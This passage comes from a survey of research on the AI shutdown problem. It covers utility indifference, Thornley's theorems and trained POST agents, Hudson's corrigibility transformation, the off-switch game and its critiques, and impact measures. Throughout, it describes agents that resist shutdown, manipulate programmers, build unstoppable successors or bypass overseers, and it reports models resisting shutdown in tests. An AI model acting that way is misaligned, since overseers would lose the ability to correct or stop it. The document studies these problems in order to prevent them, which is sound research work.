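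Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", after David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory. That theory recommends whichever action would be the best news about how things will turn out, even if the action does nothing to cause the good outcome. The same incentive that appears in the harmless-looking example of the coin and toy arm could lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Conversely, if the programmers would tend to stop the agent just when things are going very well according to N, which may be mistaken, the agent has an incentive to change the programmers.

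The arm doesn't contradict the theorem about manipulation, which measures ordinary utility by the average of N given that the button isn't pressed. The arm raises that average by 5.

It is hard to see how anyone would have found this by discussing the idea in words. The instruction "Compensate the agent for what it would have achieved if nobody had pressed the button" has at least two meanings, which is easy to miss because it sounds complete. It could refer to what the agent expects in the cases where it sees no press, or to what it would get if someone had disconnected the button. The two amounts are equal as long as presses are unrelated to everything else the agent cares about, but they differ when an arm links the button to the coin. A modeller has to pick one to write down *f*, and the example then takes a few lines of arithmetic. The trouble with successors is a weaker case for formalism,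 because Soares and colleagues had put successors on their list of demands before they wrote any formula. The mathematics still showed that the agent will not accept even the smallest loss to avoid that trouble, and it showed which other demand was the cause.

Several later repairs had the same difficulty. Arbital describes an agent that always gives N a weight of 75% and S a weight of 25%, whatever the real chance of a press. If an asteroid is almost sure to hit the Earth, this agent commits itself to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes, so the Earth is safe in the worlds without a press. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered making the assumed chance of a press match the real one. In the asteroid case there may then be no stable choice, since each commitment changes the chance of a press and makes the opposite commitment look better. They proposed instead that the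 agent reason about the button as though nothing else caused it to be pressed or not. The suspected problem was that such an agent would assign almost no probability to the world it lives in.

### Thornley's theorems

*Corrigibility* examines particular utility functions, which leaves open whether a different one would do better. Thornley later proved three theorems from more general conditions on an agent's preferences.

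In the first, an agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it thinks at least one step ahead, and that it does not mind tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what follows a press.

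The second theorem shows how hard it is for the agent to have no preference either way. Its key condition is completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option creates a preference. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer among lives of the same length, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

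The third theorem shows that an agent willing to wait for larger rewards will in some cases accept a loss now to affect whether someone presses its button later, and that the more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept. This is a problem because patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

Thorstad accepts the first theorem but doubts that it describes the case people worry about, in which humans have asked the agent to stop. A dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Thornley's agent likewise prefers to keep running before anyone asks it to stop, but the theorem does not determine what it prefers afterwards. An emphatic request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, which is the idea behind the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes will therefore not be indifferent between tampering with the button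 after such a request and leaving it alone. Thornley responds that nobody knows how to train an aversion to every form of tampering. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe. Who is right depends on what training instils, which the theorem can't establish.

### Giving up complete preferences

Thornley takes the theorems to show that a safe agent must violate at least one of their conditions. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes violating completeness, by training agents to have preferences between possible trajectories with the same shutdown time but never between trajectories with different shutdown times.

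People often have incomplete preferences. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, and still have no preference between pistachio and mint with chips. Giving each flavour a single number cannot represent these preferences. As Thornley defines the terms, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

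Thornley argues that such an agent won't choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent never treats any length of life as impossible, so resisting only makes some lengths more likely than others. Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent will never give anything up merely to shift probability from one length to another.

An agent that cares only about paperclips can either allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping after one step with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of stopping after two steps with 3. If it resists, it ends up with one fewer paperclip at each length, but the odds reverse, giving a 10% chance of stopping after one step with 0 and a 90% chance of stopping after two with 2. Resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2, so an expected-utility maximizer resists. Thornley's agent compares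 the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 if it stops after one step, and 3 rather than 2 if it stops after two, so it allows shutdown. It acts as if it were sure that it could not change its chance of being shut down at any moment.

The agent is reckless, as such a person might be. In another of Thornley's examples, honest work earns a user $1 now and almost certainly leaves the agent running to earn $100 more. Stealing earns $2 now but will almost certainly get the agent shut down. On average, honest work brings in $100 and theft brings in $3. The agent steals anyway, because theft earns a dollar more for any given length of time the agent runs. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. That is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, though it is less reassuring if the reckless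 act does permanent harm.

The problem of managing the news also returns. Suppose the agent has already earned $2 and is about to see a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the agent will earn nothing more. If it lands heads, the agent could earn $3 more, but people will probably shut it down first. Building a robot in advance that resists shutdown on heads raises the agent's average earnings in a long life from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leaves them at $2 in a short one, so the agent builds the robot if doing so costs nothing. Thornley concedes this but expects little harm from it in practice, because the agent has to commit before it sees the coin, and committing will usually cost something. Thornley's answer about successors is also partly practical. An agent that copies itself produces copies with the same preferences, and making a capable helper with different preferences would take a separate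 training process, which people could watch for.

### Tests on trained agents

Unlike utility indifference, this proposal came with a way of training agents, which Thornley set out in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). The agent repeats the same small task many times without being able to remember which lengths of life it chose before, and it earns less for choosing the same length again. In the version later used in experiments, the trainers multiply the reward by

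λ^(*p* − (*i* − 1)/*k*)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the current run, *p* is how many earlier runs had the same length, and *k* is the number of lengths on offer. Say that λ is 0.9, that there are two lengths, and that the agent has chosen the long one twice. On the third run, another long life multiplies its reward by 0.9 and a short one by about 1.11. Since it can't remember, the best it can do is choose at random.

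*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to train agents in this way. The agents were very simple and collected coins in a gridworld, and the method worked. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) used neural networks and tested them on 200 gridworlds held out of training. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so the networks can choose how long they run. Networks trained with the new reward collected about 74% of the coins available in the run length they chose, against 64–67% for networks trained with an ordinary reward. They scored about 0.75 for randomness in choosing a length, where choosing two lengths equally often scores 1, while the networks with an ordinary reward scored 0.

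The same team fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. On 1,000 new questions, the model chose the long life 436 times and the short one 564 times, and always took the better coin for the length it had chosen.

These results show that trainers can get small systems to choose in the pattern Thornley wants. They don't yet show that this pattern keeps an agent from resisting shutdown, which Thornley's proofs are supposed to establish. Cullen and colleagues began to examine this with 100 questions in which one option brought a higher expected reward but weakened human oversight, while the other kept oversight and gave more reward for a given length of life. The ordinary model weakened oversight 91% of the time and the new one 47%. The drop is large, but the figure should be close to zero if the model followed Thornley's theory. One would expect about the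 same figure from a model that had only learned to pick at random between a long life and a short one. Cullen and colleagues leave a direct test of shutdown resistance to future work.

Thorstad objects to the measure of usefulness because it compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the length of life it chose. An agent can therefore get the maximum score while passing up a longer life in which it would have collected far more coins. This loss grows without limit as more coins are placed out of reach of a short life. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley's theory predicts a smaller loss in the wider world, where agents choose between probabilities of different lengths, but nobody has tested that either.

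### Transforming a goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps complete preferences and changes the agent's options instead. The construction starts from any ordinary goal and gives the agent a way to refuse updates without losing any value. An update is any change of goal that people make through the proper channel, including shutdown. Because the agent loses nothing by refusing, it has no reason to give up value to sabotage updates. Hudson then replaces the goal with a new one that immediately rewards each action with the long-term value it would have had under the old goal if the agent refused all updates. The agent receives this reward whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

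Suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off-switch costs 1, people will want to stop the agent, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the old goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The old goal favours doing the task and refusing updates. The new one favours doing the task and accepting them.

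Like utility indifference, Hudson's proposal bases the agent's reward on what it would achieve without a shutdown. But it uses the other meaning of "without a shutdown", which is that the button has no effect. In the coin example, the agent would value the arm as though a press did nothing. The coin would then still be fair and the arm would be worth 5 minus the utility lost in building it, so the agent would just watch the coin.

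Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates, and that the agent performs as well as it would have under the old goal until an update arrives. The construction meets every demand on the 2015 list except the one about successors, which Hudson addresses in an extension. That extension penalizes any action that creates an agent that is not corrigible, and assumes that the designers already know which actions those are. It also lets an agent refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, which Hudson grants may be hard to build.

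The other assumptions are substantial too. The agent has to be myopic, maximizing only its immediate reward, although that reward is an estimate of long-term value. The result about performance requires that the world respond to an action in the same way whichever goal the agent has. The construction discourages only interference that lowers the agent's reward, so an action that blocks updates without lowering it remains a problem. The designers also have to give a powerful system a working means of refusing correction, then rely on a small bonus to stop it from using it. This is harmless in a model where the agent maximizes exactly the reward it was given, but it might not be in a trained network that has learned something slightly different.

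Hudson tested the construction in two gridworlds. In one, adapted from the off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues, the agent had to accept a legitimate shutdown signal but disable an illegitimate one. Agents with the transformed goal usually did both, and agents trained in other ways almost never did. The other gridworld tested whether an agent would accept a change of goal. The construction again did best, but giving the agent a large reward for accepting the change also worked well.

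### Whether the frame misled

Soares and colleagues ended by suggesting that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximization altogether. It is therefore unclear whether the difficulty they found comes from corrigibility itself or only from the kind of agent they assumed.

The difficulty is arguably general. Thornley's theorems don't assume a full utility function, only conditions that look like ordinary competence. Managing the news reappeared ten years later in an agent with incomplete preferences, under a proposal designed to avoid the earlier problems. The basic pressure also exists however the agent is formalized, because an agent pursuing something over time does better if it keeps running.

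*Corrigibility*, however, shows only that two ways of combining N and S fail. It contains no impossibility theorem, and says only that "it seems possible" that no simple combination of that form will work. Hudson's agent is still a maximizer, and in theory it avoids managing the news and, with the extension, the problem with successors. Utility indifference and Thornley's proposal both evaluate actions conditional on when, or whether, shutdown occurs, and an agent can exploit that by making shutdown depend on something it cares about. So the fault seems to lie in this way of making an agent neutral about shutdown, rather than in maximization itself.

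The frame may also have misled by assuming an agent that has a fixed goal and would lose by stopping, which makes the problem one of how to compensate it. If a system has no such goal, or if one of the things it wants is to respect people's decisions about when it runs, there is nothing to compensate. Soares and colleagues did want a system that in some sense understood that it might be flawed, but they wrote that they were "not even close to being able to formalize" one, and worked on the part of the problem they could formalize.

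Developers are attempting the other part without formalizing it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude generally to put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is close to what the 2015 modellers wanted, but it uses ordinary language and explanations where they had hoped for a definition.

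Thornley thinks this kind of training is a sensible line of defence but doubts that it will always work. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour, or the system might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards. Nobody can yet reliably check what it has learned, and it might start working against its developers partway through training. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown also depends on complicated facts about what people want, since a system that avoids shutdown by satisfying its user is doing its job, unlike one that manipulates the user. Some leading language models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, though Thorstad reports that clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any recorded run of an agent into such a test.

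The 2015 list of demands is more useful to people designing these tests than the 2015 formulas. Many AI agents now write software and start other agents as part of their work. A tester can test whether such an agent will accept a small delay to keep what it builds easy to stop. The agent with the heavy machinery refused that trade.

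## The off-switch game

Utility indifference treats a press of the button as a loss of utility for which designers must compensate the robot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the press as evidence that the robot was about to do something people don't want. A robot that tries to serve people can use this evidence, so it has a reason to keep the switch working.

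### The game and the theorem

A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

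Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's goal is the human's utility. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. With such a human, by the theorem, waiting is never worse than the robot's other two options, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The proof is short. When the robot waits, the human's choice replaces a negative U with 0 and leaves a positive U alone, so the payoff is the larger of the two, max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least U and at least 0. The same must hold on average:

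E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting never does worse than acting or switching off. It does better than acting when U is negative, and better than switching off when U is positive. The expected gain from waiting rather than acting is the probability that U is negative times the average loss when it is.

The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. If the robot were switched off at random, regardless of U, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that case to the indifference results of Soares and colleagues.

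Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original paper, later illustrated the game with a hotel booking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) extends the example. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice but is uncertain of its value to her, which Rob considers equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 units come from avoiding a 40% chance of an average loss of 20.

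Neth also considers a more confident Rob, whose estimate runs from −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains only half a unit by doing so.

Neth reports that Russell considered the theorem an important step towards "provably beneficial" AI and called the off-switch problem "the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems". The 2016 paper ended more cautiously, describing systems that are uncertain about their utility function as "a promising area for research".

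### Mistaken answers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that their theorem depended on a competent human. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off-switch. To study such cases, they modelled a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, later worked out exactly when a robot waits for such a human. If its estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits as long as μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. A robot with a firm opinion, or a low opinion of the human's judgement, goes ahead by itself. Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues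 found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants defers more but is less useful.

Neth's human can make a mistake however much is at stake. With probability ε, the answer Rob receives is the opposite of what Alice really prefers, perhaps because Rob misheard, or because Alice was lying or deceiving herself. For the confident Rob, the value of asking has two parts:

- Alice would like the hotel and the answer is yes: 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 = 40.5 − 40.5ε
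- Alice would dislike it and the answer is still yes: 0.1 × ε × (−5) = −0.5ε

When the answer is no, the payoff is 0. Asking is therefore worth 40.5 − 41ε, compared with 40 for booking outright, so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

The threshold is this low partly because of the numbers chosen. In Russell's original version, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and acting without asking is worth 10, so Rob keeps asking until nearly 31% of answers are wrong. But Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob will not ask, and we would expect a capable assistant to become more confident as it gets to know its user.

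Rob can be better off without Alice's answer, even though free information is not supposed to hurt, because deferring to an answer is different from learning it. A robot that learns Alice's answer can still choose what to do, whereas a robot that defers has to do what she says. Suppose that 2% of answers are wrong. Deferring is then worth 39.68. If Rob hears the answer and remains free to choose, it gets 40, because it books the hotel whatever Alice says. Even after a no, Rob calculates that the booking is worth about 2.8 on average, since the no is fairly likely to be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. The analogy holds only if the human's answers are reliable. If they are not, the robot may have a reason to learn the answer without having any reason to defer to it.

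### Agents that would rather not know

Neth also objects to the theorem itself, a result about information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good assumed that the information is free, that the agent maximizes expected utility, and that it is certain to update its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule.

Designers might have good reasons to build agents that break these assumptions, such as an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that uses ranges of probability when the evidence is too thin for a single number. Both kinds sometimes prefer to avoid free information, the first because evidence can be misleading. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine could at best approximate it, and a sensible machine would know this. Neth shows that if an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, however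 small, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information.

This objection seems weaker than the one about mistaken answers. Showing that there is "some situation" where a robot wouldn't defer doesn't show how often it would meet one, and an approximate reasoner might defer nearly always. Neth replies that one failure could be irreversible, and that defenders of the approach have given no argument that failures would be rare. That is a fair reply to someone who claims a guarantee, but it gives less reason to expect failures in practice than the objection about mistaken answers does, because every day people give misleading answers about what they want.

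### A mistake in the reward model

In the theorem, the robot doesn't know the value of U but is right about everything else. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers have made an error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework to which the off-switch game belongs, in which a robot works out what a human wants from what the human does.)

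In Carey's game, a robot can do a safe job worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky job is therefore worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky job at 2 or 54, so it chooses that job whatever the human tells it about θ. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so the human loses on average whatever she does.

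An off-switch that the robot may choose to obey makes no difference, because a faulty robot expects a payoff of 2 or 54 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. A hard-coded stop, which overrides the robot's choice, helps because the human can ask for the safe job and stop the robot if it starts the risky one. She then gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

Carey then gives the robot a detour around the point where the stop works. A faulty robot takes the detour, which brings back the expected loss of 2.5. If the designers add a large reward for shutting down, robots without the fault shut down too, and the human gets nothing. The designers can instead compensate the robot for shutdown with a simple form of utility indifference. This works if the detour lowers the robot's reward by 0.01 and fails if the detour raises it by 0.01.

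People want an off-switch for the occasions when something else has gone wrong, so it is fair to hold programming errors against the off-switch game, even though every safety method can fail if somebody programs it badly. The result depends on the robot giving no probability to its formula being wrong, not on the 10% figure, which is invented. For the theorem to cover this case, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which Carey considers computationally out of reach. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that still works when much of the rest of the system is wrong. The robot would also need some small incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within the same framework, but doesn't describe one.

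### What only the robot knows

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. This assumption is least plausible for the systems that worry people most, which may have more sensors and process information faster than their overseers. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues give each player private information but keep the other assumptions, including that the human is rational and shares the robot's goal.

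In their main example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
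| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, the average is 2, so she agrees. Their average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So the best plan sometimes bypasses the human, even though neither player has made a mistake or has the wrong goal.

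Part of the explanation is that, under the better plan, a human who receives a question can infer from it that the code is modern. If the assistant could tell her the code's type, it could ask every time and they would earn 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is among the best plans if the assistant can convey everything it has observed, or has observed nothing useful that the human lacks.

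Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human at first sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, and the assistant always asks. When she can see the full number, their best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but to get it the assistant has to run one of the two types of code without asking.

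More communication can also make the assistant defer less. In an example from the full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the assistant can face three situations. In the first two, acting is dangerous unless the human knows which of the two it is. In the third, acting without approval is a decent bet. If the assistant can't send any messages, it does best to defer in all three situations, for an average payoff of 7.5. If it can choose between two messages, it can use them to tell the human which of the dangerous situations has arisen, and act alone in the third, for an average of 9.75. With these exact payoffs, an assistant that always defers can also average 9.75 by using one message for two situations, but a slightly higher payoff for acting in the third situation would make acting alone the better choice. Having two messages makes it worthwhile to distinguish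 the dangerous situations, but two are too few to distinguish all three.

In all these examples the human benefits when the assistant doesn't ask. Garber and colleagues still see a problem, because the payoff in a model may leave out part of what people care about, and because designers should know when a system would bypass them, even if bypassing them is sometimes right. They don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They also note that the original result holds only if giving feedback is no burden to the human. The confident Rob gains half a unit by asking, so if answering takes time and attention worth more than that to Alice, Rob should book the hotel without asking.

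### More than one robot

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several agents with one overseer. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. A campaign that runs alone gets the whole budget. If both run, they split the budget 40/60, and their joint value is the average of their separate values, weighted by budget share. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer knows the true values but chooses with some noise.

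If either agent has switched itself off, the other prefers to wait for the overseer, by 0.49 to 0.48. But when both are running, the only stable outcome without random choices is that both launch without asking. An agent that waits allows the overseer to run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to be bad. Each agent launches its own campaign to prevent that.

These agents were barely willing to wait even when alone. With these settings, an agent stops waiting once it expects its campaign to be worth more than 0.5. The failure also requires an overseer who makes mistakes, since agents would lose nothing by waiting for one who always picked the best remaining option. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure for many other ways of combining the two values. They prove that agents who would each defer alone also defer together if the joint value is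 the sum of the separate values. A small departure from a sum can break this. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own will no longer wait when the other acts.

### Whether a robot should always obey

Defenders of the approach can accept many of these results and deny that they are failures. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others argued in 2017 that a robot should not always obey a human who behaves irrationally. Carey recounts their proof that a robot can expect to lose nothing by departing from the human's orders if its beliefs about what she wants are correct. The car with the toddler is an obvious case. A Rob that books the hotel because 2% of answers are wrong also decides sensibly if its estimate of Alice's tastes is sound.

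Neth accepts this but thinks it gives up what made the game attractive. Designers seemed not to need to write down a correct reward function, because the robot would defer anyway. Once answers can mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts from, and a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down. In Neth's more worrying case, adapted from Russell, a robot is fairly sure we would accept a permanently orange sky as a side effect of stopping climate change. If its prior is bad, it may go ahead without asking, for the same reason that Rob books the hotel.

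Milli and colleagues proposed a check for such errors. The robot obeys for a trial period and compares the human's orders with its own predictions of them. If it predicts them well, it starts using its own judgement. Otherwise it keeps obeying. Carey describes a robot that passes this test but is still dangerous. Its model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions are perfect, but when it takes over it always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will not shut down once it has taken over.

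Neth describes the objections as compatible with the defenders' more modest claim that we should teach AI agents what we want as we go along, instead of giving them a fixed reward function. Carey's robot would have been safer with some doubt about its formula. But that doubt has to include the possibility of the actual mistake, and designers can't check that it does unless they already suspect the mistake.

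### Putting deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives up on deriving deference from uncertainty. Nayebi's agent has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. wait for the human's approval
2. keep the off-switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid actions that close off future options
5. do the task

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five objectives, with weights far enough apart that the lower ones can't outweigh the higher ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task scores between −10 and 10, with a weight of 1. Waiting scores 1 and anything else scores −1, with a weight of 43, so the agent loses 86 points if it doesn't wait. Truth has a weight of 22 and its score can vary by 2, while keeping options open has a weight of 21 and its score can vary by 1. The most the agent could gain from those two and the task together is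 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so it always waits.

Nayebi proves that in a single round of the game with private information, every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then does the task as well as it can. Because the first objective rewards waiting, the theorem holds regardless of who knows what or how often the human errs, and so avoids the problems that Neth and Garber and colleagues found. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed why a robot might defer without such a reward, whereas Nayebi assumes the reward and shows that the other objectives cannot outweigh it.

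The theorem has its own demanding assumptions:

- The designers can supply accurate scores for all five objectives. In the version for learned scores, the error in the combined score has to be small for every possible history, while tests of a trained network cover only a sample of them.
- The human switches the agent off whenever she should expect its action to do harm, and being off is not itself harmful on average. Nayebi needs both conditions to show that the agent benefits people, and proves that an agent can be fully correctable and still do harm.
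- Every agent that this one creates inherits the same five objectives. The designers have to build this in, and an attacker might remove it.

The extension to many rounds has a condition that is even harder to meet. In that version, a reward one round later counts only γ times as much as a reward now. The theorem requires its smallest safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. That margin is less than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight, so γ must be below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one, and such agents would be of little use for work that takes many steps.

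### The theorem and the slogan

None of the critics disputes the 2016 theorem. Carey agrees that it applies if the robot's prior and reward model have no errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also stated its main conditions in the paper. They wrote that the robot's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about the human's preferences, together with the assumption that the human chooses well, and they showed how the incentive weakens when the robot is less uncertain or the human chooses less well.

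The phrase "provably beneficial" did more to mislead, because it suggests that the proof covers the benefit to people. The proof covers only a robot that is right about everything except the value of one action, and people most need an off-switch when a robot is wrong about something else. "The Off-Switch Game" (2016) bears some of the blame, since it suggests that its two players could at the extreme stand for the human race and all AI systems, and expresses confidence that its core insights generalize. But the later counterexamples don't undermine the theorem as a how-possibly explanation, because it still refutes the idea that a goal-directed machine must treat its off-switch as a threat.

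We would need evidence of why a trained network defers to say more than that about it. The models suggest a test. If a system defers because it is unsure what people want, it should defer less as it becomes more confident about what they want or trusts its user less. If it defers because its training rewarded deference directly, as in Nayebi's scheme, neither change should make much difference.

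## Impact measures

Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room will probably not think to add that it should leave the vase alone, and the next room will contain something else that nobody thought to mention. An impact measure replaces the list of things to leave alone with a single penalty for changing the world. One example is the term in Nayebi's model that is meant to keep future options open. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it might be easier to capture a rule of thumb like "low impact" than to specify exactly what people want. Krakovna also pointed out that many feared catastrophes are side effects, including the classic example of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because its only task is to make them.

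### A reward minus a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave such proposals a common form:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state the designer compares the world with, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β is a weight. A suitable weight makes the penalty for breaking a vase greater than the value of the time saved by walking through it, without making the penalty for breaking eggs greater than the reward for making an omelette.

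They compared three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, but had taken all its earlier ones.

The deviation d also comes in several versions. If the quickest way from state x to state y takes n steps, the reachability R(x; y) is γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if there is no way at all. A simple measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(current; baseline). It hits its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over every state s in the set S of possible states:

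d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Each further broken vase puts more states out of reach and raises the penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals in place of states. They expected designers to make mistakes in the reward function and correct them later, which is no use if the agent has already wrecked the factory. So the agent should stay able to pursue whatever goal it receives next. Nobody knows that goal yet, so the designer picks N auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could expect to collect of auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then pursued i as well as possible, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. In its simplest form, attainable utility preservation gives the agent

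R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where R is the task reward and λ the weight.

Suppose that a robot can walk into a vase or step around it, and that there are two auxiliary goals, getting the vase onto a shelf and standing at the window. Each goal pays 1, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. If the robot does nothing now, it will be four steps from getting the vase onto the shelf, so that goal is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66. With invented distances for the other cases, the values are:

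| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Walk into the vase | Step around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shelf | 0.66 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Standing at the window | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

Suppose the shortcut earns 0.8 on the task, the way round earns 0.7, and only this step's penalty counts. The robot then steps around the vase if the penalty weight λ is between about 0.33 and 10. With a smaller λ it breaks the vase, and with a larger λ it stays where it is.

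### What the gridworlds clarified

The three baselines sound almost interchangeable in words. Krakovna and colleagues built small gridworlds in which they lead to different behaviour.

In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With relative reachability as the deviation measure, and with γ below 1, the agent learned to behave as follows:

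| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away from the person | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

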